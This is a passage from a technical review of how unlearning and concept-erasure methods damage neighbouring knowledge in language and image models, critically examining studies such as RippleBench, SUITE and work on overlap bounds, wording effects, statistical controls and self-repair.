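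The distances came from a separate, small text-embedding model, so Su and colleagues could predict part of Llama's damage without looking at Llama's activations. If a damage table shows only that similar topics are damaged together, a researcher could have guessed that from the texts. To learn something about a particular model, the researcher would have to show that its activations predict the damage better than an outside measure of similarity does.

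In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did use a language model's own representations to measure distance, and found that retained examples closer to the forget set changed more after unlearning. For 95% of the retained examples, the distance changed by less than 2.8% during training, so a measurement from before unlearning still described the model afterwards. When they sampled the nearest retained examples more often during training, the score for neighbouring knowledge rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. This supports the idea that the damage is concentrated nearby, but protecting nearby knowledge can also hide overlap, as AlphaEdit's protection can.

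### Measuring overlap between regions

Wang and colleagues measure how much a concept's region overlaps with those of other concepts. They widen each region by a small radius, then define the overlap coefficient κ as the fraction of the target concept's widened region, by volume, that also lies in the widened region of at least one other concept.

Nobody can compute such volumes in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so they estimate κ from samples:

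1. They record 50 activations for each concept, at one layer in the middle of the network and halfway through the making of a picture.
2. From ten plausible candidates they select the target's neighbours, whose average activations lie close to the target's.
3. They set the radius to the median distance between two of the target's own activations.
4. They count the fraction of the target's activations that have a neighbour's activation within that radius.

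The estimate of κ for "horse" in Stable Diffusion v1.4 is 0.81. "Mare" alone covers 78% of the horse activations, and the other six neighbours add three percentage points. "Castle" has six neighbours, including "fortress" and "palace", but each covers at most 12% of the castle activations, and κ is 0.27.

They then prove a lower bound on the damage:

*γ* ≥ *κ*(1 − *ε*)/*L*

Here *ε* is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the erased model still draws the target. *γ* is a limit on the average distance that erasure moves the activations for non-target prompts. *L* is a limit on how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. Erasure must lower the probability of drawing a horse from 1 to at most *ε*, so it must move each horse activation by at least (1 − *ε*)/*L*. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse region, so erasure moves their activations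 in that part too. The average movement for non-target prompts is therefore at least κ times the movement for horses. With *L* estimated at 0.174 and *ε* set to 0.05, every horse activation must move by about 5.5 units. The bound is then 4.4 units for "horse" and 1.5 for "castle".

The second step depends on what Wang and colleagues call the minimum-displacement assumption, under which successful erasure must move every activation in the target's region by some minimum amount, whichever prompt produced it. For a prompt that produces an image of a horse, this follows from the first step. But a donkey prompt whose activation lands in the same region produces no horse, and the definition of erasure doesn't require that activation to move. An edit could separate the two prompts at an earlier layer, where their activations may differ more, and then move only one. The assumption rules this out,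 so it already includes the claim that overlap causes damage. Wang and colleagues checked the assumption for six methods that erase "horse". All six moved the neighbours' activations more than those of unrelated concepts, which shows that these methods behave roughly as assumed but not that every method must.

The proof also assumes that at least a fraction κ of all non-target prompts land in the overlap, but κ instead measures how much of the horse region other concepts cover. The experiments use 65 concepts, so if only the seven neighbours of "horse" reach its region, at most 7 in 64 non-target prompts (11%) can land there, far below 81%. The bound is more plausible if the average covers only the neighbours.

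### How much the targets can show

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on five targets. Some prompts named the target, and others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a jockey at a racetrack. They measured damage to the neighbours as in the horse experiment. Averaged over the targets, no method both erased more than 90% of the target and preserved more than 80% of the neighbours.

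The table gives the share of neighbours that survived for each target. STEREO searches for inputs that still bring the target back and suppresses everything they have in common. ESD is a milder form of retraining. Seven methods have separate figures for each target, and the last column shows the best result among those that erased at least 90% of the target.

| Target | κ | STEREO | ESD | Best method with 90% erased |
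|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 83.0% | 98.2% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 87.4% | 72.4% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 81.1% | 71.4% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 58.0% | 67.4% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 93.5% | 63.1% |

Under STEREO, the neighbours of "castle" fared best and those of "dog" worst, and the whole ranking matched the order of κ. However, only "castle" has a clearly different κ, and the four animals have almost the same value. With 50 activations per concept, an estimate near 0.8 has a standard error of nearly 0.06, so the difference between 0.81 for "horse" and 0.82 for "bear" is well within sampling error.

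To fill the gap, Wang and colleagues added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, whose κ values range from 0.37 to 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average preservation fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The rank correlations between κ and preservation within single methods ranged from −0.2 to −0.7. For STEREO, the rank correlation across all ten targets is −0.81, which is decent evidence of a trend for that method.

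Part of the trend may come from the choice of neighbours. All five neighbours of "dog" are dogs, such as labradors and beagles, and a model that can no longer draw dogs shouldn't draw labradors either, so some of the damage counted as collateral is intended. Four of the five neighbours of "bear" are bears and four of the seven neighbours of "horse" are horses, but only the kitten among the neighbours of "cat" is a cat in the everyday sense. Across these four animals, the share of neighbours that are kinds of the target rises in the same order as κ and the damage. For snake, fish and tree, every neighbour is a kind of the target. Their κ rises from 0.37 to 0.63, but STEREO preserved 25%, 23% and 27% of their neighbours, which shows no clear trend.

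Wang and colleagues also measured how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations for the original five targets. The distance was 76 for castle and between 233 and 257 for the animals, nearly proportional to κ. They take this as a sign that STEREO operates close to the bound, though elsewhere they describe its damage to castle's neighbours as well above the bound. But they measured the distances at a later layer than the one they used for κ. At that later layer, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. Dividing the distances by these values gives 195 for castle and 651 for cat, so the distances are not proportional to κ when both are measured at the same layer.

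The estimate for "castle" is unstable in other ways too. It rises from 0.27 to 0.77 if the researchers record activations earlier in image generation, and it is 0.72 in another model, SDXL. In SDXL, "castle" falls between "cat" at 0.65 and "dog" at 0.92. ESD preserved 90.9% of the neighbours for cat, 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog. This is the predicted order, but three targets would fall in that order by chance one time in six. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, ESD gave the reverse of the predicted order for the same three targets. In a third model, FLUX, the estimate was close to 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot, so κ could not be used, although erasure still harmed related concepts much more than unrelated ones.

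### From damage back to overlap

Predicting damage from overlap is easier than inferring overlap from damage, because the researcher can measure overlap before unlearning and knows which method will be used. Inferring overlap from damage requires separating the effect of overlap from the effects of the method and its strength. In the gradient formula, a large overlap with a small step can cause the same damage as a small overlap with a large step.

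Rearranging the bound of Wang and colleagues shows which conclusions it allows:

*κ* ≤ *Lγ*/(1 − *ε*)

If a method erases the target almost completely and does little damage, the overlap must be small. If it does a lot of damage, the bound allows any amount of overlap, because unlearning can disturb the model in ways that have nothing to do with the target. Ablation removes one known direction, so damage beyond that of a matched random removal was much more informative than zero damage.

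STEREO, for example, did more damage than necessary when it erased "castle". It destroyed 68% of the concept's neighbours, which by itself would suggest heavy overlap. SEOT, a method that alters the representation of the prompt and leaves the weights alone, erased 98% of castles while preserving 98% of their neighbours.

Low damage is informative only if the method erased the target. "Dog" would look like the most isolated of the five targets if ESD were the only method used, since 93.5% of its neighbours stayed intact, but ESD left a quarter of the dogs in place. A researcher ranking concepts by overlap should therefore try several methods, discard those that don't erase the target and use the smallest damage among the rest, as in the last column of the table. That column follows the order of κ, but it covers the same five targets and the same neighbours, some of which ought to disappear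 with the target. Even the smallest damage found is only an upper limit on the damage that erasure requires, since an untried method might do less.

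## Measuring how far the damage spreads

To build a damage table, a researcher has to choose which concepts to test, how to order them by distance from the target, how strongly to intervene, what to count as damage and how often to repeat the measurement. Making any of these choices poorly can create a pattern that looks like concept geometry, or hide a real one. For example, a researcher who removes "horse" and tests only "donkey" and "castle" will miss any damage to "saddle".

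### Which concepts to test

Studies of unlearning usually test some general knowledge and a set of neighbours, the concepts that seem most likely to be damaged. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) describe three kinds of neighbour for a model that has to forget the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi. Direct neighbours have a factual link to the target. Florence is one, because Varchi was born there. Indirect neighbours are things of the same kind, such as other Italian historians. Syntactic neighbours are questions with similar wording, so "When was Donald Trump born?" is a neighbour of "When was Benedetto Varchi born?"

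The rule for selecting neighbours can exclude important ones. Some data sets accept two entries as neighbours only if their Wikipedia pages link to each other. Bushipaka and colleagues point out that this excludes Florence as a neighbour of Varchi, who was born there, because his page links to the city's page but not the other way round. A table built this way couldn't show damage spreading from a person to a birthplace that doesn't link back.

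The model must also be able to answer the test questions before unlearning. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, kept only questions the model answered correctly beforehand, though some of those answers may be so fragile that almost any change to the model would make them wrong.

### Damage as a function of distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, automated the choice of neighbours and gave each one a distance. They started from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and proceeded in four steps:

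1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the main topic of each question, which gave 584 different topics.
2. A search system ranked Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic and kept the nearest thousand.
3. Claude extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The researchers tested a model on these questions before and after unlearning, and averaged the loss at each distance.

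The damage at distance *x* is the average drop in accuracy, *U*(θ, *c*) − *U*(θ′, *c*), over all concepts at that distance, where *U*(θ, *c*) is the accuracy of model θ on concept *c* and θ′ is the unlearned model. The benchmark has 352,961 different questions, with about 2,600 to 2,750 at each position in the ranking. For the anthrax attacks of 2001, the nearest article is about turning anthrax into a weapon. By position 500, most articles are unrelated to the topic.

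Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. For all eight, the damage shrank with distance from the unlearned topics, but the pattern differed between methods. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, left accuracy well below its original level at every distance.

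Accuracy was also far lower on the original WMDP questions than on the new questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave most of the underlying concept in place. If so, even the diagonal of a damage table can mislead, because a model may fail the questions about anthrax and still know a great deal about it.

However, the two sets of questions differ in their answer keys as well as in distance. In the generated questions, the correct answer is C 44% of the time and B 38% of the time. A model that always chose C would score 44%, compared with 25% on a test with evenly spread answers, so guessing may account for part of the gap. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't affect before-and-after comparisons, since both models answer the same questions. But it could affect them if unlearning changes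 which letter the model picks most often when it guesses.

Position in the ranking is a rough measure of distance. Wikipedia has so many articles about influenza that the 400th may still be closely related, while for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may be off the subject. The search for Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, also returned an album and the colour orange. Rinberg and colleagues asked people which of two topics was closer to a third. People agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was among the nearest ten and the other was distant, but only at chance level when both were distant. The ranking can therefore be used to compare broad bands, but not positions 200 and 210. Cosine similarity between the articles' embeddings is easier to compare across topics, and by that measure the gap between the WMDP questions and their neighbours was smaller.

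### Curves that hardly differ between models

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B. The curves had the same shape as those for Llama 3, a similar size near the target and the same rate of recovery. The researchers take this to mean that the curve depends on the unlearning method and not on the model. The evidence is stronger for ELM, which they ran on all four models, than for RMU, for which they list runs on only Llama 3 and Zephyr.

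If they are right, a curve of damage against distance is almost no evidence of how a particular model arranges its concepts. But the curves would also agree if the four models had learned similar arrangements from similar text, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues is evidence against the idea that only the method matters, since the same removal did less damage in models where biology shared less structure with other knowledge.

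Averaging may also hide differences between models. Suppose that donkeys and zebras are equally far from horses, and that removing "horse" makes one model lose 30% of its knowledge of donkeys and 10% of its knowledge of zebras, while another loses 10% for donkeys and 30% for zebras. Both models lose an average of 20% at that distance, so their curves match there.

To learn about the model, a researcher should therefore look at departures from the curve. The researcher would subtract from each cell the average damage at that cell's distance, then check whether the remainders agree when different methods remove the same concept from the same model, and whether they change when the model changes. RippleBench isn't suited to this because each method removed all 584 topics at once, so each combination of model and method fills only one row of a damage table. Its five questions per article are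 also too few to measure a single cell.

### Wording as a second kind of distance

Distance in meaning is also not enough to predict which questions the model will answer worse. Chang and Lee removed knowledge of ten famous people from Llama 3 8B, then tested it on questions about three kinds of neighbour. For a target such as J. K. Rowling, these were people in the same profession (Mark Twain), people closely associated with her (Emma Watson), and unrelated people in questions worded like those in the forget set ("When was Nelson Mandela born?"). They measured similarity of wording by masking the names and dates, counting the edits needed to turn one question into the other, dividing by the length of the longer question, and subtracting the result from 1.

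Similarly worded questions were damaged the most under all four unlearning methods. The other two kinds of neighbour did not differ significantly from each other. The damage was worst when questions combined similar wording with a shared profession or a close association. Someone who measured only distance in meaning could see the damage to Mandela's birth date and conclude that the model stores Mandela near Rowling.

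Wording and meaning are hard to separate here. Every question of the form "When was X born?" asks for a birth date, so the damage could follow the kind of fact as well as the words. When Chang and Lee rephrased the test questions, the similarly worded group still lost more, which suggests that the exact words aren't the whole cause. Closeness to the forgotten people doesn't explain the damage well either, because among similarly worded questions, those about companies, products and other non-human subjects generally lost more than those about people.

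*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in the opposite process, when an unlearned model recovers forgotten answers after further training on harmless text. Earlier work had attributed the recovery to text on the same topic, but its sets of text differed in size, so some gave the model more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of steps and took the best result for each set, most of the related texts' advantage disappeared. "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much Harry Potter trivia as text about Harry Potter did.

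In their own experiment, they made a model forget ten invented authors, then trained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, even though the training text contained them. Training on the questions about different authors, which were worded like the forgotten questions, restored the names within a few steps. The gradients of those questions were also much closer to the gradients of the forgotten questions, which fits the formula for how a gradient step spreads.

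This is partly because unlearning raised the loss more on stock phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", than on the names themselves. When Yoon and colleagues rephrased the forget set in many ways, the loss rose about equally on both. On questions about the other authors, whom the model was supposed to remember, the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones was then 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. Part of the improvement came from unlearning in fewer steps. Repetitive wording in a forget set can therefore cause a lot of damage that has little to do with how the model relates the concepts.

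*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SUITE, a test set that measures these kinds of damage separately. One of its four targets is the Challenger disaster, the loss of a space shuttle in 1986. Semantic neighbours come in 16 tiers, from other facts about the same shuttle (tier 0) to distant topics. Syntactic neighbours, such as "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?", copy the form of a forgotten question. Lexical neighbours share a word with the target but not its meaning, such as a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest point of the Mariana Trench.

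The table shows how much accuracy Llama 3.2 3B lost on each kind of question, as a percentage of its original accuracy. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent, PDU limits how far performance on the retain set may fall, and JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea".

| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Similar wording | Shared word | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
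| GradDiff | 100% | 62% | 61% | 83% | 40% | 26% |
| NPO | 64% | 42% | 20% | 28% | 17% | 1% |
| PDU | 73% | 33% | 29% | 44% | 9% | −1% |
| JensUn | 100% | 0% | 9% | 33% | 9% | −2% |
| RMU | 100% | −4% | 6% | 6% | 20% | 2% |

JensUn did no damage to tiers 1–5, but the model lost a third of its accuracy on unrelated questions with similar wording. A shared word mattered more with RMU, which made the model produce gibberish for all ten test questions containing "Challenger". When the researchers wrote the word in lowercase, the model gave plausible, though often wrong, answers. RMU had tied the change to a particular token, much as the ROME edit to Mayakovsky also affected Bukovsky through the names' shared ending.

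Two details make these figures less reliable. The training data already included retain questions from tiers 1–5, which probably protected those tiers. Tier 0 has only 25 test questions, and the original model answered 11 of them correctly. When Peleg and colleagues added similarly worded and shared-word questions to the training data, along with tier 0 and other material, GradDiff's accuracy across all retained questions rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model.

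A damage table should therefore record wording and shared words as well as meaning. A researcher can ask about each concept in several forms, some close to the forget set and some not, and treat damage as evidence of a link between concepts only if it appears in every form.

### Comparing at matched removal

A difference between two footprints may reflect only a difference in strength, as Dolgova and Stich showed with their regression example. To address this, Chang and Lee tuned each method until its forgetting score fell between 0.65 and 0.75. Ong and colleagues scaled their steering doses to the range in which the model stayed coherent.

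It is more informative to run each intervention at several strengths and plot damage against removal. Peleg and colleagues published the numbers needed for this plot when they varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Removal is the percentage of 25 facts about the Challenger disaster that the model no longer revealed in response to any test question. Damage is the accuracy the model lost on all retained questions, as a percentage of its original accuracy.

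| Method | Learning rate | Removal | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.0000003 | 60% | 10.4% |
| GradDiff | 0.0000004 | 92% | 14.3% |
| GradDiff | 0.0000005 | 100% | 19.0% |
| GradDiff | 0.000001 | 100% | 22.3% |
| PDU | 0.000001 | 0% | 2.5% |
| PDU | 0.000003 | 64% | 8.4% |
| PDU | 0.000005 | 80% | 14.9% |
| PDU | 0.000008 | 84% | 20.5% |

PDU does slightly less damage than GradDiff at 64% removal but clearly more at 84%. The GradDiff figures, 10.9% damage at 64% removal and 13.3% at 84%, come from a straight line between its first two points. Comparing PDU at 64% removal with GradDiff at 100% instead makes PDU look less than half as harmful. Dividing damage by removal wouldn't have corrected that comparison, because PDU's damage per point of removal rises from 0.13 points at the lower strength to 0.24 at the higher one.

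The small difference between the methods at 64% removal may be noise. As JensUn's learning rate increased, accuracy on retained questions fell from 49.5% to 46.3%, rose to 48.8%, then fell to 47.2%. The 2.5-point rise corresponds to about 5 points of damage in the table, which is more than the difference at 64% removal but less than the difference at 84%.

The same procedure works for the rows of a damage table. For each target, the researcher intervenes at four or five strengths, plots one curve for every non-target concept, and reads all the curves at the same level of removal, say 80%. A level below 100% is best, because GradDiff's damage kept growing after there was nothing left to remove. Some curves may also show two levels of damage at the same level of removal. This could happen with ELM in RippleBench, where accuracy fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered.

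The result also depends on how the researcher measures removal. After RMU training on only direct questions about the disaster, the model stated 4% of the facts when asked directly, but it named the event for all of them when the question supplied the fact and asked which event it belonged to. With JensUn, the figures were 0% for direct questions and 12% for reversed ones. Testing with direct questions alone would show little difference between the two methods, even though RMU had removed hardly any of the knowledge.

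### What to count as damage

Multiple-choice accuracy is easy to score but insensitive, as the small drops in the quiz by Su and colleagues showed. Measuring the probability of the correct answer can reveal a loss before the model's answer changes. Chang and Lee averaged this probability with scores for word overlap, similarity of meaning and factual agreement, and reported the change as a percentage of the original score. Percentages make easy and hard concepts comparable, but they become unstable when the model knew little beforehand, as in tier 0 of SUITE.

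Researchers often ask another language model to judge free-form answers. In tests by Peleg and colleagues, the judge agreed with people about whether the text was gibberish for 274 of 278 answers. It was much less reliable when it had to choose the better of two answers. It gave conflicting verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, excluding pairs it called a tie in both orders.

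A wrong answer may also show where the damage came from. On harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", the model unlearned with NPO twice mentioned the disaster, while the JensUn model often answered with a string of "No". The JensUn answers suggest that a trained refusal had spread, which is different from losing the knowledge.

### Separating damage from noise

Suppose that 20% of the questions about a concept go from right to wrong after an intervention, and 5% go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 15 points. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of that drop is about 5 points, so the damage is fairly clear. With five questions, it is about 21 points, so the drop is almost no evidence of damage. RippleBench can therefore give a precise average curve but can't measure the damage to a single article. Even the curve is less certain than it looks, because each question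 appears at nearly eight distances on average, so different points on the curve share many questions.

A large table will contain false alarms. With 20 concepts there are 380 cells off the diagonal, and a 5% significance test would flag about 19 of them even if no intervention had any side effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.00013, which makes a single false alarm unlikely but can miss moderate damage. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells, here to about 5%, provided the tests are independent or depend on one another only in certain ways. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than 0.05*k*/*m*, and counts all cells up to that rank as damaged. If the 40th smallest p-value is 0.005, it passes,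 because the limit at that rank is 0.0053.

To check how reliable the whole table is, a researcher can split the test questions into two halves, build a table from each and correlate the entries. Rephrased versions of a question, and questions drawn from the same article, have to stay in the same half, or the correlation will be too high. The full table is more reliable than the correlation *r* suggests, because each half contains only half the questions. The usual estimate of its reliability is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). Ong and colleagues found correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, which imply reliabilities of about 0.84 to 0.92 for their full tables. Noise at this level would explain little of why cosine similarity predicted their side effects so poorly.

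The two halves can also agree for uninteresting reasons. If some concepts are damaged no matter what the researcher removes, both tables will show it, so it is worth subtracting each column's average before correlating them. Both halves also test the same altered models, so any quirk of a training run will appear in both. To detect such quirks, the researcher has to repeat the removals with different random seeds and compare the tables.

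## Separating shared representation from other causes of damage

Even a precise damage table can mislead, because some causes produce damage between concepts that share no structure, and others hide damage that shared structure would otherwise cause. Most of these causes leave recognisable traces, and researchers have found controls that expose them.

### Damage to everything

Gradient ascent is the clearest source of general damage. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a "catastrophic collapse", in which a language model quickly becomes useless because training keeps pushing the loss up without ever settling. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a collapsed model what an invented person's parents did for a living, and it kept repeating the word "always". This counted as perfect forgetting on three standard metrics. Even short of collapse,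 *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent's harm to other data followed the same trend as its effect on the target data, and was similar in size. The basic controls are testing a set of unrelated concepts and checking that the model still writes fluent text.

Part of the damage may come from the size of a change and where it enters the model. Removing a random direction is often too small a change to control for this. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a control of equal size. They studied image classifiers built from a series of blocks, and ablated one block at a time by replacing its output with its average. This adds a vector Δ, the average minus the original output, to the activations. For the control, they shuffled the entries of Δ before adding it at the same place, so the change had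 the same length but no longer matched what the block had computed.

In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention blocks, ablating a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change did. In MambaVision-T, which mixes attention with another type of block, the two did almost the same damage, with an average difference across blocks of between −0.044 and 0.016 points (90% interval). Ablating a single MambaVision-T block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so there was little room for a difference. But the attention blocks were several times as sensitive as the others to a change of a given size. To use this control for a concept, a researcher could subtract the same amount along a shuffled copy of the concept's direction, and count only the additional damage from removing the concept itself.

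The same ablation can also differ in strength from one input to the next. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure strength with matched pairs of prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron's activation is *a* on one prompt and *a*′ on its partner, setting the neuron to a value *v* gives a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/(*a*′ − *a*), with *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2

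A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron is at 5 for a true statement and at 1 for the false version. Ablating the neuron by setting it to zero is meant to remove its signal, but for the true statement this is a dose of −1.5, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false one. For the false statement it is a dose of 1.5, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. Setting the neuron to 3 would remove the difference between the two prompts.

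### Concepts that break easily

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) gave an early demonstration that damage can depend on what a researcher tests, in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*. They used 21 tasks, each a choice between two answers. For each task, they trained Llama 2 7B on correct answers, then on random ones, and tested it on new questions. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, on judging whether one sentence followed from another, but was still 86% on easy science questions.

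They then trained the model on random answers to one task and tested it on another. How much it forgot depended mostly on the task tested, not the task trained on. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess when asked whether one sentence followed from another. On many tasks, accuracy fell more after training on random answers to a different task than after training on random answers to the same task. These losses are therefore a poor measure of how much two tasks share a representation, since they would place science questions closer to sentence inference than to other science questions.

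Harder tasks weren't consistently easier to forget. The model forgot more on tasks where it had been less confident in its answers and where its activations varied less from question to question, although only the second predictor appears in the paper's conclusion. Neither predicted which individual questions the model would forget. The overall trends were similar in GPT-J and GPT-2, and when the researchers used wrong answers instead of random ones. They also report similar forgetting with 100 and 1,000 training examples. But a task of yes-or-no reading questions ended at 77% with the smaller set and 50% with the larger, so any one task's position is uncertain.

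In steering experiments by Ong and colleagues, the size of a side effect depended more on the behaviour tested than on the behaviour steered. A fragile concept therefore has large losses throughout its column of a damage table, even in the rows for unrelated removals.

### Subtracting strength and fragility

A difference of differences can correct for both a strong removal and a fragile test concept. Suppose a researcher removes four concepts and measures these invented accuracy losses, in percentage points:

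| Removed | Horse | Donkey | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | – | 24 | 12 |
| Donkey | 10 | – | 4 |
| Castle | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Violin | 6 | 12 | – |

"Donkey" drops 24 points when "horse" is removed, but "horse" drops only 10 when "donkey" is removed, so the damage looks mostly one-way. Removing "castle" even seems to harm "donkey" more than removing "donkey" harms "horse".

Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the loss to concept *j* when the researcher removes concept *i*. The correction needs another tested concept, *k*, and another removed concept, *l*, as controls:

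link from *i* to *j* = (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*ᵢₖ) − (*D*ₗⱼ − *D*ₗₖ)

The first bracket compares two losses from the same removal, so the strength of that removal cancels out. The remaining difference may only mean that *j* is more fragile than *k*. The second bracket uses an unrelated removal to measure that difference in fragility, and the formula subtracts it.

- Horse to donkey: (24 − 12) − (12 − 6) = 6
- Donkey to horse: (10 − 4) − (6 − 6) = 6
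- Castle to donkey: (12 − 6) − (12 − 6) = 0

The first two lines use the loss to "violin" and the removal of "castle" as controls. The third uses the loss to "horse" and the removal of "violin". "Horse" can be a control there despite its link to "donkey", because the calculation includes only the losses to "horse" from removing "castle" or "violin".

After the correction, "horse" and "donkey" are linked in both directions, and "castle" has no link to "donkey". The raw results were asymmetric only because removing "horse" did more general damage than removing "donkey", and because "donkey" was more easily damaged than "horse".

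This conclusion assumes that the effects of strength, fragility and the link add up. If they multiply instead, a removal twice as strong doubles every loss. Removing "castle" lowers "donkey" by 12 points and "violin" by 6, and removing "horse" lowers them by 24 and 12, exactly twice as much. On this assumption, removing "horse" does no special damage to "donkey". Removing "donkey" would still lower "horse" by 10 points when the expected loss is 4, so the link would be one-way after all. Measuring the damage to another unrelated concept could show which assumption is right. If removing "castle" lowers "cactus" by 12 points, then removing "horse" should lower it by 18 if the effects add and by 24 if they multiply.

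The controls must also be unrelated to the target concept. Violin bows are strung with horsehair, so a model might link "violin" to "horse". If that link caused 4 of the 12 points that "violin" lost, then the loss due to the link between "horse" and "donkey" would be 10 points, not 6. Taking the median of several controls reduces the effect of one bad choice.

The correction also fails when accuracy falls to the level of guessing, because a concept that starts 15 points above that level is unlikely to lose 24 points. The correction adds noise too. If each of the four cells has an independent standard error of 5 points, the result has a standard error of 10, so a link of 6 points could easily be due to chance.

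### When later layers make up for the loss

Self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated part, hides damage instead of creating it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate for the ablation of single attention heads, across the kinds of text they train on. This repair was incomplete and noisy, and varied between heads.

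In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how much damage backup attention heads can hide. GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, by predicting the recipient's name. Three attention heads help to produce "Mary". Ablating all three changed the gap between the model's scores for the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

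To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablated each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking's score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore responded to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

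Researchers could use the same approach to check a zero in a damage table. If removing "horse" doesn't seem to harm "donkey", they can look for components that matter more for "donkey" after the removal, hold those components at their original values, and measure the damage again. When Gong and colleagues did this with the backup heads, the model's preference for the correct name dropped sharply.

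Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components don't switch on after an ablation, but were already working against the ablated component. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the judgement. They changed these neurons by different doses and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution reliably followed a straight line:

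*E* = *own* + *γ*λ

Here *own* is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, and *γ* is its response to the main neurons. *γ* was negative for 52 components, which makes them counterweights. A counterweight with *own* = 2 and *γ* = −2 contributes nothing in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and contributes 2 after an ablation to dose 0. It follows the same rule throughout, even though it looks like a dormant backup that has switched on, so the counterweight account may be compatible with what Gong and colleagues observed.

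The lines predicted contributions at held-out doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range, though other smooth curves might have done as well. The researchers chose the 81 components for their effect on words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) offers some support, since it reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token, even without ablation.

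Suppression between concepts can also produce negative entries in a damage table, meaning that removing one concept improves the score for another. If a component activated by "horse" normally suppresses "zebra", removing "horse" will raise the score for "zebra". A researcher who looked only for losses would miss this connection.

Damage may also be missing because the removal was incomplete. Davies and Khakzar stress that after Elazar and colleagues erased a property from an early layer of BERT, a new probe could often detect it in a later layer. Probing the later layers is therefore a simple check to make before interpreting a lack of damage.

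### Lost knowledge or suppressed answers

A model can stop giving right answers and still hold the knowledge behind them. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on random answers, a linear probe on its activations could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, even on tasks where the model's own answers were no better than chance.

Further training can also test whether collateral damage comes from lost knowledge or suppressed knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the language model Yi 6B forget a set of texts by gradient ascent. Its accuracy at predicting words fell from 78.9% to 60.3% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 50.9% on the retain set. They then trained it briefly on the forget set alone. Accuracy on the forget set rose to 76.9%, which proves little because the training supplied those texts again. But accuracy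 on the retain set also returned to 65.5%, though the training didn't include those texts. This suggests that unlearning had suppressed the model's knowledge of the retain set, not erased it.

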